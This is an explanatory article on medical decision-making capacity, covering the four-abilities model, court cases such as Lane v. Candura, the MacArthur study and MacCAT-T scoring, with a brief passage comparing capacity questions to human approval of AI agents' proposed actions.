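# Decision-making capacity: the four abilities, risk-relative standards, and human approval of complex AI plans

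## What decision-making capacity is and why it is assessed

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. When an adult has it, other people must normally honour her decision even if they think it foolish, and when she lacks it, someone else decides for her. Doctors and judges most often have to assess capacity when a patient refuses a treatment that the people around her think she needs.

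Rosaria Candura was one such patient. In the spring of 1978 she was a 77-year-old widow in a Massachusetts hospital, with diabetes and gangrene in her right foot and lower leg. Surgeons had removed a toe in 1974 and part of the foot in 1977, and now they wanted to amputate the leg. The Press reported in *Court battle over old woman's wish to die* (1978) that they gave her a 90 per cent chance of recovery. She agreed to the operation, then withdrew her consent that morning. In May a doctor who had known her for years persuaded her to consent, but she changed her mind again. She told some of those who asked that she had been unhappy since her husband's death, did not want to burden her children or end up in a nursing home, did not believe the operation would cure her, and did not fear death. Her daughter asked a court for the power to consent on her behalf. Her sons would agree to the operation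 only if their mother wanted it.

A probate judge gave the daughter the power to consent to the operation, but the Massachusetts Appeals Court reversed the decision within the month in *Grace R. Lane vs. Rosaria Candura* (1978). The probate judge had found too little evidence that Mrs Candura reached her refusal by a rational process. The appeals judges reasoned that the law presumes an adult is competent, so the daughter had to prove that her mother was not. There was plenty of evidence that Mrs Candura's train of thought wandered and that her sense of time was distorted, but none that connected these lapses to her decision about the operation. When people asked her about it she was sharp, and she understood that refusing it in effect meant choosing to die.

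The family quarrelled over decisional authority, the right to have others honour one's decision. Capacity is the ability that ordinarily gives a person that right. If the daughter had won, she would have become her mother's surrogate, the person who decides for someone who lacks capacity. She lost because of the presumption of capacity, the rule that others must treat an adult as having capacity until somebody shows otherwise. Children are presumed to lack capacity until somebody shows otherwise, according to *Children and bioethics*, an article on consent in medicine and research.

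American courts tend to use the word "competence" where British courts use "capacity", and some authors use "competence" for a judge's ruling and "capacity" for a clinician's assessment. Jennifer Hawkins and Louis Charland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* (2020), point out that this second distinction breaks down in practice, since a clinician's assessment usually has legal force until someone challenges it in court. They sensibly treat the two words as synonyms.

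A person who loses authority over a decision can still influence it. In the Court of Protection case *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), a 73-year-old man who heard the voices of angels and of the Virgin Mary refused an amputation. Mr B lacked capacity, but the English judge, Peter Jackson, met him and then ruled that surgery against his will was not in his best interests, although he would die without it. Lucy Series's *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions* (2016) notes how much weight the ruling gave to what Mr B wanted, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's commentary on the case is titled *Capacity is not an off switch*.

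### Informed consent and the two errors

The modern idea of capacity grew out of informed consent, the doctrine that doctors and researchers need a person's free and informed agreement before treating or studying them. It arose in the second half of the twentieth century in reaction to paternalism, the practice of overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Clinicians had little need to judge which patients could decide for themselves until patients were given a say in their care.

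Many health professionals now think of informed consent as a checklist. The doctor must disclose the relevant information, and the patient must understand it, choose voluntarily, and have capacity. Capacity is the ability to understand given a decent explanation, so a patient who has it may still fail to understand on a given occasion because her doctor hurried or mumbled. In *Making Health Care Decisions*, a report on medical ethics for the United States government, the President's Commission (1982) therefore said that a professional faced with a mistaken decision should first help the patient towards a more accurate picture, and should not treat the mistake as proof of incapacity. Nor does the patient need to understand everything. The widely used account by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, as *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* describes it, requires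 only a sufficient level of comprehension.

Capacity is assessed because a patient's own choice is usually, but not always, the best guide to what is good for her. The Commission imagined a man in the prime of life who has a heart attack while winning a poker game and refuses to go to hospital until he has played out his hand. If the other players respect his wish, he has decided for himself, but he has also risked the long, full life that he apparently wants. Self-determination includes both making one's own choices and securing one's own goals, which usually go together but conflict in his case.

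A capacity assessment can go wrong in two ways. An assessor may find a capable person incapable, which takes away her power to run her own life, or find an incapable person capable, which leaves her alone with a decision she cannot make and with its consequences. Hawkins and Charland count both as serious moral failures. Better assessment reduces both errors, whereas merely stricter assessment protects more incapable people but also overrides more capable ones.

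Abandonment is the harder error to notice, because nobody complains. *Informed Consent* (1985), an article in the Journal of Family Practice, drew on a study for the Commission in which researchers watched staff and patients on the surgery and cardiology services of a teaching hospital. In 13 of 101 cases, someone raised, or might have raised, a question about the patient's competence, and the staff paid little attention. These were doubtful cases at a single hospital, so the figure doesn't show how many patients lacked capacity. Still, it fits poorly with the Commission's belief, for which it admitted having no data, that the problem was quite small.

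### Status, outcome and function

By the 1970s several tests of competency were in use. Loren Roth, Alan Meisel and Charles Lidz described five in *Tests of competency to consent to treatment* (1977): whether the patient shows a choice at all, whether the outcome of the choice is reasonable, whether she has rational reasons for it, whether she is able to understand, and whether she does understand. They found that the circumstances in which the issue came up determined which tests people stressed. Mrs Candura's case, a year later, fits this finding. Nobody questioned her competence until she withdrew her consent, and even during the appeal the hospital was ready to amputate if she said yes.

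The Commission distinguished three approaches to judging incapacity. Under a status approach, the assessor considers only the category the patient belongs to, such as children or people with a psychosis. Under an outcome approach, the assessor considers what the patient chose, and finds her incapable if the choice reflects unusual values or rejects accepted medical wisdom. Under a functional approach, the assessor considers how the patient actually makes the particular decision.

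Judging capacity by status works well enough for unconscious patients, but badly for categories whose members differ, such as older children. A court order that puts someone's money in a guardian's hands also does not show that she is unable to decide about her own health. The Commission rejected the outcome approach outright, because judging capacity by the "correct" answer takes the decision away from the patient, and the test is loose enough to be applied to some patients and not to others. It also refused to count any expressed preference as proof of capacity, because that would not protect the poker player. It chose instead to assess function, meaning whether the patient can understand the facts and the alternatives, weigh them against her own values, reason about them and give her reasons. Later writers divided the task into four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and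 expressing a choice.

The Commission kept the other two approaches in limited roles. It used status only for the extremes: children under about 14, the comatose and people with the most severe intellectual disabilities. It used outcome as a trigger for assessment, since a doctor's opinion that a decision is unreasonable was to be "the beginning—not the end—of an inquiry". Patients who accept their doctor's advice therefore receive almost no scrutiny. The Commission knew this was illogical, since whether a patient agrees with her doctor does not settle whether she has capacity. It argued that the surrogate for an agreeable patient would usually be a relative who also deferred to the doctor, so an inquiry would take away the patient's say and rarely change the treatment. That argument is fair where the doctor's advice is usually good.

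### What most accounts take for granted

Hawkins and Charland identify five assumptions behind virtually all current work on capacity. The most constraining is inclusivity, which holds that most ordinary adults must have capacity most of the time. An account that fails this condition is wrong for that reason alone. Society lets people make most of their own choices, including harmful ones, and it would be odd to require much more of them in hospital. This is also why capacity is not simply the ability to make autonomous decisions as philosophers describe them. Hawkins and Charland remark in their *Notes to Decision-Making Capacity* that theorists of autonomy seldom try to make sure that most people qualify. Some evidence suggests that ordinary patients can meet a more modest standard. In the Commission's survey, which recorded physicians' impressions and did not test patients, 48 per cent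 of physicians thought that at least nine in ten of their patients could understand most aspects of their condition and treatment, given reasonable time and effort. Another 34 per cent put the share between 70 and 89 per cent.

Capacity is also specific to a decision. Some choices are harder to understand than others, and a person's abilities can vary from hour to hour. A drug may leave her drowsy until it wears off, for example, and moderate dementia may be worse among strangers. Assessors should therefore choose the most favourable conditions they can. For the same reason, the mini-mental state examination, a quick check that asks patients where they are and has them count back from 100 in sevens, is no longer accepted as a test of capacity. It is less settled whether capacity applies to a particular decision or to a type of decision. The systematic review *Should Assessments of Decision-Making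 Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* could classify 24 publications on this point, of which 17 tied capacity to the particular decision and the rest to the type. Anyone who ties it to the type will find it hard to say that a patient can have capacity to accept an amputation but not to refuse one.

The four abilities come in degrees, but an assessment of capacity ends in a yes or no, because a patient either has the final say over an operation or does not.

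A person with unusual values can still have full capacity. A patient may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, for example, or stop dialysis because she finds life on it unbearable. To allow for such choices, most theorists assess how a person decides, by asking whether her beliefs and values are consistent with one another and whether her choice serves what she cares about. The philosophers Charles Culver and Bernard Gert disagree. They describe a severely depressed patient whom no other treatment has helped and who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of terror, although she once consented to it and benefited. Her reasoning is consistent, since she would rather die than have the treatment, but Culver and Gert would call her incompetent because most reasonable people would judge her choice irrational. A purely process-based view has no comfortable answer to this case. But Culver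 and Gert's standard would also make respect for the dialysis patient's refusal depend on what most people consider a bearable life, and clinicians have largely declined to adopt it.

A diagnosis does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity. 39 Essex Chambers' summary of the English case *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2014) describes a 62-year-old woman with paranoid schizophrenia whose gangrenous foot had mummified and come away from her leg. Surgeons wanted to remove part of the leg to reduce the risk of infection, and her psychiatrist thought she lacked capacity. Peter Jackson, the judge who later decided Mr B's case, held that she could make up her own mind. University Hospital Southampton's *Determining incapacity* quotes him as saying that the temptation to judge capacity by whether someone has accepted medical advice is "absolutely to be avoided". Even so, the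 law lets doctors detain psychiatric patients whom they consider dangerous to themselves or others, and often treat them, whether or not they have capacity.

### Ability, threshold and evidence

A finding of capacity combines three judgments that people often make at once, about ability, threshold and evidence. In Mrs Candura's case, these were how well she could understand and weigh the fact that refusing treatment meant dying, how well she needed to do so to have capacity, and how strong the evidence was that she met that threshold.

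Two psychiatrists testified about her. Dr Kelley thought her incompetent, partly because she would not discuss the operation with him, which he took to mean that she could not face it. Dr Zeckel, who had got her to explain herself, thought her competent. The Massachusetts Appeals Court saw no real conflict between them about the underlying facts, and both men attributed their disagreement to philosophy. Zeckel would give patients the benefit of the doubt about their own lives, and Kelley had spent his career keeping people alive. The testimony the court quoted doesn't show whether Kelley wanted a higher threshold for competence or stronger proof that she met the same threshold.

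*Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, a philosophical article, traces many flawed discussions to a failure to separate competence as a matter of degree from competence as a verdict. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draws a further distinction between what capacity is and how anyone can know that a person has it. The Commission blurred this distinction in 1982. It wrote that when the consequences are substantial, there is a greater need to be certain that the patient has the necessary level of capacity, which is a point about evidence. Its next sentence allowed a lower level of capacity when little is at stake, which is a point about the threshold. Writers have disagreed ever since about whether a riskier decision requires more ability or only better proof of the same ability.

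The same questions arise when a person approves what a machine proposes. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, often many in sequence, on behalf of a person, called its principal. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse an action the agent proposes. The Commission held that people's choices deserve respect even if "an expert (or a computer)" could choose better, and it accepted that a patient's decision always follows a long series of choices made by others. However, its reason for not questioning the capacity of patients who agree to treatment was that a surrogate would usually have agreed too. That reason offers little reassurance when an approval prompt is meant to catch proposals the principal should refuse.

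## The four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and choice

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out the four-abilities model in 1988 and worked it out in detail over the next ten years. It became the dominant account of capacity partly because they designed it to fit the law American courts already applied, and partly because they added a structured interview, the MacCAT-T, that clinicians could learn quickly. They describe a patient as having several "decision-making capacities", and use "competence" for the state in which these are intact enough for others to honour her decision. Most theorists accept that capacity requires all four abilities to some degree, but they disagree about whether someone who has all four can still lack capacity.

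### The abilities one at a time

Expressing a choice means reaching a decision and making it known. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting* (McNeilly, Maggiore and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ambulance crews ask a patient who refuses to go to hospital, "Given what we have discussed, what would you like to do?" A stroke patient who can answer only by blinking has this ability, but a patient who cannot move at all lacks it, however clear her mind, because nobody can find out what she wants. A patient too torn between the options to settle on one also lacks it. The paper also calls for a consistent answer, which is harder to apply because a person who changes her mind for reasons is not confused. Mrs Candura, for example, wavered over her amputation but could explain her final answer.

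Understanding means grasping the facts that bear on the decision: the illness, the proposed treatment, its risks and the alternatives. The assessor explains these and asks the patient to restate them in her own words, because a patient who repeats the explanation word for word may only have memorised it. Follow-up questions test whether she can draw out the obvious implications. A patient who says "they want to take the foot off" but cannot say what will happen without the amputation has not shown understanding, though she may after another explanation.

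Appreciation means believing that the facts are true of oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how it differs from understanding with a case adapted from one published in 1984. An elderly woman with dementia has gangrenous feet, and her surgeons want to amputate them because they think she may otherwise die. She can repeat all of this back to them, but she seems confused and talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. She understands what her surgeons believe but does not believe it herself, so she meets the standard for understanding but probably not for appreciation.

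McNeilly and colleagues would test appreciation by asking the patient what could happen to her if she accepted or declined treatment. The woman with gangrene might answer correctly by repeating her surgeons' prediction, even if she didn't believe it. An assessor would learn more by asking whether she thinks the surgeons are right, or by letting her talk about what she expects to happen next month.

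Disbelief alone is not a failure of appreciation. A Christian Scientist who thinks that only prayer can heal her passes, because her disbelief comes from her religion. A man with psychosis in intensive care may understand that the staff are calling him gravely ill but think that he is well and that they are not really doctors. He fails, because his disbelief comes from a delusion. The assessor therefore has to judge where a belief came from as well as whether it is false.

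Reasoning, in this model, means being able to consider several possible outcomes and see what each implies for the things one cares about. An assessor might ask why the patient doesn't want the treatment and what matters most to her in deciding. Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, remarks that many philosophers would hardly recognise this as a reasoning requirement. The requirement is deliberately modest, since a demanding standard of logic would disqualify too many ordinary people. A man would easily pass if he refused a blood transfusion because obeying God mattered more to him than surviving, since his choice would serve his strongest aim. A woman would fail if she said that she wanted above all to keep her sight, accepted that she would go blind without an operation, and refused it without being able to say why.

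### How much appreciation to require

On the minimal reading, appreciation means believing the facts, and many theorists require nothing more. In their 1989 book *Deciding for Others*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that a patient must also be able to imagine what it would be like to live through each outcome, and must take that into account when she decides. This more demanding reading is attractive because someone choosing between an amputation and death has not fully taken in the choice if she has no sense of what life without the leg would be like.

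Numerous studies have found that most people are bad at affective forecasting, which is predicting one's own future feelings. If capacity required accurate forecasting, most ordinary adults would lack capacity for the decisions that matter most, so the demanding reading fails the inclusivity condition. Assessors also can't easily tell whether a patient has imagined a future vividly or only described it well.

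This argument rules out a fixed requirement that patients imagine outcomes accurately. It does not settle whether a patient who forecasts far worse than most people lacks something that matters, and much of the later dispute is about such patients.

### The MacArthur study

In *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, Grisso and Appelbaum (1995) measured the four abilities in 75 hospital patients with schizophrenia or the related schizoaffective disorder, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease, in three American cities. For each patient they also recruited a healthy person from the same area, matched on age, sex, race, education and occupation. Including heart patients let them separate the effects of mental illness from those of being ill and in hospital.

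To test understanding, interviewers read out five paragraphs about an illness and its treatments and asked people to explain them, first after all five and then one paragraph at a time. To test reasoning, they asked people to recommend a treatment for an imaginary patient and scored the explanation, for instance on whether it compared the options and considered their consequences. They also set short problems about probability and consistent preferences. To test appreciation, they asked patients how much they agreed with statements about their own illness and treatment. Patients scored low for denying their illness only if they denied symptoms documented in their records. They scored low for doubting treatment only if they still doubted it after the interviewer asked them to suppose that their reason was false.

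Grisso and Appelbaum set the cut-offs for understanding and reasoning so low that fewer than 5 per cent of any healthy group fell below them. They did not test appreciation in healthy people, who had no illness to acknowledge, and they chose an even more cautious cut-off for it. The table gives the percentage of each group that scored in the impaired range and the percentage that scored adequately on every measure.

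| | Schizophrenia | Depression | Heart disease | Healthy community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired understanding | 28 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Impaired reasoning | 24 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Impaired appreciation | 23 | 12 | 2 | not tested |
| Adequate on all measures | 48 | 76 | 88 | 96 |

About three-quarters of the patients with schizophrenia performed adequately on any one measure, although most of them were only a few days into a hospital stay. This is strong evidence against judging capacity by diagnosis. Among these patients, those with the most disordered thinking tended to do worst on understanding, but the link was too weak for an assessor to infer incapacity from symptoms.

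Only 48 per cent of the patients with schizophrenia did adequately on all three measures. If the same patients had failed every measure, about 72 per cent would have passed all three. If the three impairments had been unrelated, about 42 per cent would have. The actual figure is much closer to the second, so the measures largely picked out different people. For example, a patient could explain her treatment well and still deny that she was ill.

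*Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions* analyzed groups of the same size and diagnosis with a slightly different cut-off and reported the same result. The data did not support some writers' suggestion that anyone who met the strictest legal standard would also meet the rest. An assessor who has to apply several standards must therefore test each ability separately, and a court that looks only at understanding will find a different set of patients incompetent from a court that looks only at appreciation.

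Choice, the fourth ability, hardly distinguished the groups. Only 3 per cent of patients with schizophrenia failed to name a preferred treatment for the imaginary patient, compared with 12 per cent of their healthy counterparts, so indecision about someone else's treatment is a poor sign of incapacity.

The study also bears on the President's Commission's decision not to question patients who agree to treatment. Grisso and Appelbaum cited research in which about 7 per cent of psychiatric inpatients refused treatment, while between 23 and 52 per cent of their own patients with schizophrenia were impaired, depending on whether one counts a single measure or all of them. Most impaired patients were therefore agreeing to treatment. Sending them all to court would have been slow and expensive, so Grisso and Appelbaum suggested extra teaching or an independent review of the patient's care. Their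 data give some support to teaching, since every group understood more when the information came a paragraph at a time. The average score of patients with schizophrenia rose from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 10, though a severely disturbed minority still did badly.

The figures probably understate the problem, because doctors kept some of the most disturbed patients out of the study. They also aren't rates of incapacity, because the cut-offs mark scores that are rare among healthy people, and a score that low may still be good enough for a simple decision. Grisso and Appelbaum expected that few people a court would find incompetent would do well on every measure, but that a court would find many low scorers competent.

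### Passing all four and still deciding badly

Hawkins describes a young man she calls Terence, who has had anorexia nervosa for two years. He has lost so much weight that he will probably die unless he lets doctors feed him. He says that he is ill and dangerously thin, that he may die, and that he would rather die than put on weight. An assessor finds that he has capacity, and he dies at home a few weeks later. He had all four abilities in the model, because he understood the facts, believed that they applied to him, and chose the option that best served what he said he valued most.

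Hawkins based Terence loosely on real patients. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten young women with anorexia at length and gave them the MacCAT-T. Their scores were much like those of healthy people, although two clearly lacked appreciation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they ranked thinness above family, friends, education and life itself. One said she hadn't really wanted to die but had wanted to lose weight, and "that was the main thing". Ten interviews cannot show how common such patients are, but they show that such patients exist and that the standard test can miss whatever is wrong with their decisions.

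Depression raises the same worry, and there is more evidence about it. In the MacArthur study, 76 per cent of the depressed inpatients did adequately on every measure, and the severity of their symptoms was not significantly related to their scores. Appelbaum, Grisso and three colleagues then tested 26 depressed women who were outpatients in a psychotherapy trial. They reported in *Competence of Depressed Patients for Consent to Research* (1999) that almost all the women did well, and they again found no link between performance and severity.

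These results may mean that depression rarely damages capacity, or that it damages something the tests don't measure. Critics such as the philosopher Carl Elliott favour the second explanation. They argue that a severely depressed person can describe a risk accurately and yet not mind it, because she no longer cares much what happens to her. More testing with the same tools cannot settle this, because the critics object to what the tools leave out.

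The model does detect some of the distortion that depression causes. In the MacArthur study, the depressed patients who saw no value in treatment most often thought they were "too sick" for anything to help, and the researchers counted that as a failure of appreciation. But the model misses the distortion when the illness changes what a patient wants rather than giving her a false belief about her condition.

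### Adding emotion or values

In 1998, Louis Charland asked whether Star Trek's Mr Spock was mentally competent. He argued that any account of capacity must include emotion, because a creature with no feelings would care about nothing and so have no basis for choosing one treatment over another. Few people would dispute that, but it is harder to say which feelings impair a decision. Fear can make a patient refuse a sensible operation or a reckless one, and observers tend to call an emotion distorting when they dislike the decision it leads to. An emotional test could also harm autistic people, who may have unusual emotional responses but can still decide for themselves.

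The bioethicist Jodi Halpern argues, more precisely, that overwhelming emotion can fix a false belief about the future so firmly that no evidence will shift it while the emotion lasts. Hawkins illustrates this with a version of one of Halpern's own cases. Donna, an artist in her fifties with diabetes, was depressed after losing one leg but adjusted fully, and she faces the loss of the other calmly. After the operation, her husband tells her that he is leaving her. She then refuses all further treatment, including routine antibiotics, and accepts only comfort care. She dies of an infection days after an assessor finds that she has capacity.

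One advantage of Halpern's account is that an assessor could test it by offering Donna evidence about her future and seeing whether it makes any difference. Hawkins doubts that the standard model could use the result, because the main change is in what Donna wants. But if grief has convinced Donna that she will never enjoy anything again, she has a false belief about her own future, and a modest extension of appreciation would cover it.

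Tan and her colleagues proposed judging a patient's values by their cause. They argued that an extreme valuing of thinness is pathological if the disorder caused it, which distinguishes it from the unusual values of a Jehovah's Witness. Hawkins and Charland found several gaps in this proposal. A person might still reason well from a value that an illness caused, so Tan's group needs to explain how the cause damages the decision. If wanting to be thin is enough for incapacity, everyone with anorexia lacks the capacity to refuse treatment, and assessors are back to judging by diagnosis. The causal claim is also nearly circular, because doctors define anorexia partly by the desire for extreme thinness.

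The line between beliefs and values may also be less clear in anorexia than the model assumes. Hope, Tan and others compared a patient's feeling that she is fat to an optical illusion. She may feel fat while knowing that she is dangerously thin, just as a stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. When doctors ask her to justify refusing food, she cannot offer the feeling as a reason, so she says she would rather risk death than gain weight. Hope and his colleagues suspect that she did not clearly hold this preference before the conversation and constructed it to satisfy the doctor. If they are right, an assessment can create a value that the assessor then feels bound to respect.

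*Beyond Principles* (Tsigkaropoulou, Gonidakis and Michopoulos, 2026) describes a continuing debate among clinicians over whether extreme denial of the illness comes close to delusion, in which case it would fall under appreciation after all. It also notes that Scottish law allows doctors to intervene when a person's decision-making ability is significantly impaired, even if she has not entirely lost capacity.

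### Authenticity, and the charge of penalising unusual choices

Another proposal, from the psychiatrist and bioethicist Scott Kim, is to assess whether the values behind a decision are really the patient's own. He calls this the ability to value. Assessors would ask whether the patient is acting out of character and, if so, whether her new values appeared with a mental disorder or an event linked to it. His example is a depressed man who stops taking his medication and soon afterwards wants to die. Kim points out that appreciation already requires a similar judgment, since assessors must decide whether a patient's disbelief comes from illness or from religion.

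The comparison is fair, but people's values change for good reasons more often than they lose touch with plain medical facts. After a long illness, someone may refuse a treatment she would once have accepted, because she now knows what it is like. Many patients with anorexia became ill so young that they have no earlier character to compare with, and some regard the illness as part of who they are. An assessor who calls their values inauthentic has to overrule them about their own identity. Kim recognizes this danger. He asks for great caution and does not treat failing his test as enough to show incapacity, so the test would change few verdicts.

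The general objection to all these proposals is that they let assessors penalise unusual choices. The model was designed without a standard for what people should want, to stop doctors inferring incapacity from refusal of treatment, as they once did. Assessors who may also ask whether a patient's emotions are healthy or her values are her own have more grounds for finding incapacity when she disagrees with her doctor.

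Hawkins accepts the history and tries to add a test that it gives no reason to reject. She redefines capacity as the ability to track one's own interests at least as well as most people can. She still requires the four abilities, and would find a patient who has them incapable only if the patient has a condition known to make serious mistakes about one's own welfare more likely than usual, and there is good evidence that she is making such a mistake.

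Hawkins measures a patient's welfare by her happiness, her suffering, and her engagement with the people and projects she cares about. Hawkins counts a mistake as serious only when the patient is about to make an irrevocable choice that is much worse for her than another easily available option. Trained assessors would have to justify a finding of serious mistake to one another, and if they could not agree, the patient would decide. A capable patient would remain free to sacrifice her welfare, for instance to spare her family expense.

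With only the first condition, any sufficiently harmful choice could count as incapacity, a view close to one that Neil Pickering and colleagues defended in 2022. With only the second, a diagnosis would be enough. Together, they lead to different judgments about people with the same illness. Terence has had anorexia for only two years and has a good chance of full recovery, so his refusal of treatment looks like a serious mistake. For a patient who has been ill for many years, with little prospect of recovery and a poor quality of life, refusing treatment is not clearly a mistake, and Hawkins would leave the decision to her.

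Some critics will call this paternalism. Hawkins answers that paternalism is objectionable when it overrides a capable adult, and that whether Terence is capable is the point in dispute. She admits that her test breaks the rule of value neutrality as people usually state it, because it considers how a choice will affect the patient's welfare. But she argues that the test serves the purposes behind the rule, because it judges the choice by how the patient would come to see it over time, and people who make ordinary bad choices still count as capable.

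This answer is better than the rival proposals' because it doesn't ask assessors to say which emotions are healthy or which values are authentic. But it does ask them to predict how a patient will feel about a life she does not want. If people are poor at forecasting their own feelings, a psychiatrist has no obvious advantage at forecasting a stranger's. The best remedy is Hawkins's suggestion to follow patients over the years and compare the lives of those who recover with those of patients who don't. She does not want anyone to adopt her test until there is such research, agreed definitions and safeguards against misuse. The research looks feasible for anorexia, since the diagnosis is clear and doctors can track recovery. It would be much harder for someone like Donna, whose state has no agreed diagnosis and may last only days.

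## How the MacCAT-T and other instruments measure capacity

The MacArthur study relied on standard paragraphs and an imaginary patient, but a doctor needs to know whether a patient understands her own illness and can think about her own treatment. Grisso and Appelbaum therefore turned their research tests into the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), and with Hill-Fotouhi they described its first trial in *The MacCAT-T* (1997). *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* quotes its purpose, which is to help clinicians "obtain and organize information" about a patient's abilities, leaving the judgment about capacity to them.

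### Preparing and giving the interview

Before the interview, the clinician reads the patient's chart and writes out what the patient needs to know about her illness and how it will probably develop, the recommended treatment and its benefits and risks, and the alternatives, including no treatment. The manual advises clinicians to concentrate on the two or three most important points under each heading. This choice affects the result, because a patient can lose marks only on points the clinician included.

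Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025), in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies*, show how hard it can be to decide what a patient must understand. They asked 25 experts about lecanemab and donanemab, two new drugs that modestly slow early Alzheimer's disease but can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain. The experts chose the three features, two benefits and two risks of each drug that a patient most needed to understand. Twenty-one of them then saw the group's choices and chose again. For lecanemab, 44 per cent first picked the overall rate of brain swelling and bleeding, and 20 per cent picked the rate of cases that cause symptoms. In the second round the figures were 29 and 81 per cent. Seeing one another's answers probably accounts for some of that agreement. No expert in either round chose donanemab's 0.1 per cent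 risk of death. The agreed list is meant for use after a doctor has fully explained the drug, but a patient could get full marks on it without knowing that donanemab can be fatal.

The interview usually takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013). The clinician explains the illness and asks the patient to describe it in her own words. If she leaves out a point, the clinician asks about it. If she still misses it or gets it wrong, the clinician explains it again and asks once more. To test appreciation, the clinician then asks whether she has any reason to doubt the diagnosis. The clinician explains the treatment and its benefits and risks in the same way, and then asks whether she thinks the treatment might help her.

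After describing the alternatives, the clinician asks the patient which option she prefers and why, and how each might affect her daily life. Finally, the patient states her choice again, and the clinician considers whether it follows from the reasons she gave.

Explaining the information again keeps the test from measuring only how well a patient listened the first time. A version of the tool adapted for people with intellectual disability, described in *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions*, included repeat explanations in its scoring. It gave 2 points for a correct answer on the first attempt, 1 for a correct answer after returning to the information, and 0 after two errors. The ordinary MacCAT-T rates the patient's final answer, however many explanations it took. *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer’s Disease* gives the scale as 2 for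 an adequate answer, 1 for a partly sufficient answer, and 0 for an insufficient answer.

### A scored example

Suppose a doctor offers donanemab to Margaret, a retired bus driver with early Alzheimer's disease, and tests her on the points that Karneboge's experts agreed on. Margaret correctly describes her illness and says it will get worse, so she scores 2 for understanding the illness. She knows that she will have an infusion at the clinic (2) every four weeks (2), but even after a second explanation she remembers the four or five brain scans only as "some tests" (1). The doctor averages the last three ratings to get her score for understanding the treatment, 1.7.

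Margaret first says that the drug will cure her. After another explanation, she says that it should slow her memory loss (2), but she is vague about whether it will help with everyday tasks (1). She knows that an infusion may make her sick and shivery (2). Even after a second explanation, she can't say that the drug sometimes causes swelling or bleeding in the brain, with symptoms such as confusion (0). Her average for benefits and risks is 1.25.

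She accepts that she has Alzheimer's and thinks the drug might help her. She wants it because it might let her stay at home for longer, and she adds that her son would have to drive her to the clinic, which the doctor had not mentioned. But she hardly compares the drug with going without it, so she loses a point for reasoning. *Accelerating the development of a psychological intervention to restore treatment decision-making capacity* gives the number of items and the range of each scale, which the table shows beside her scores.

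| Scale | What the clinician rates, from 0 to 2 each | Range | Margaret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The illness; the treatment; its benefits and risks | 0–6 | 4.9 |
| Appreciation | The illness; the treatment | 0–4 | 4 |
| Reasoning | Naming a consequence; comparing options; foreseeing everyday effects; choosing consistently with her reasons | 0–8 | 7 |
| Expressing a choice | Stating a clear choice | 0–2 | 2 |

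These scores add up to a high total, 17.9 out of 20, even though Margaret has not grasped the most dangerous effect of the drug she is about to accept.

### Why there is no total and no pass mark

The MacCAT-T manual gives no total score. Bilanakis and colleagues note that a total is hard to interpret when a low score on one scale might by itself suggest incapacity. A patient like Margaret, who explains her treatment perfectly but believes that her doctors are actors, could still get a fairly high total.

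Real patients have uneven scores too. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that 76 people with Alzheimer's scored an average of 1.8 out of 2 for stating a choice but only 0.7 out of 2 for understanding benefits and risks. A doctor who took stating a choice as a sign of capacity would have missed most of their difficulty.

The MacCAT-T manual doesn't set a pass mark, although *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* notes that other researchers have proposed some. The same understanding score may be enough to consent to a flu vaccine but too low for a drug like donanemab. On some accounts, the score a patient needs also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

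Margaret's assessor must decide whether she needs to know about brain swelling to consent, and most assessors would probably say she does. The assessor must also decide whether Margaret could learn about it with her son present or on a better day, and consider her records and the way she talks about her life as well as the interview. Two assessors might therefore give Margaret identical scores and still disagree about whether she has capacity.

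### Whether raters agree

The evidence that raters agree on scores is strong. In the first trial, three raters scored 20 patients and 20 people without mental illness. *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly*, a University of Western Ontario summary sheet, gives their intraclass correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, as 0.99 for understanding, 0.97 for choice, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation. Bilanakis and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 39 newly admitted patients in Greece and found correlations between 0.96 and 1.

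But in the Greek study, one psychiatrist interviewed each patient and the other two scored a recording. The correlations therefore show that clinicians score the same answers similarly, but not that a patient would give similar answers to another interviewer or on another day.

Scores may depend a good deal on the day of the interview. Only 38.5 per cent of the Greek patients got full marks for appreciation, compared with 78 per cent of the patients in the original trial. Bilanakis and colleagues interviewed the Greek patients within 72 hours of admission, while the American patients had been in hospital for about four days on average. The researchers suspect that treatment during the first days in hospital explains the difference, although the two groups also had different diagnoses.

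Agreement on the verdict is also good when clinicians use an instrument. Bilanakis and colleagues cite a systematic review of psychiatric studies in which the median kappa was 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

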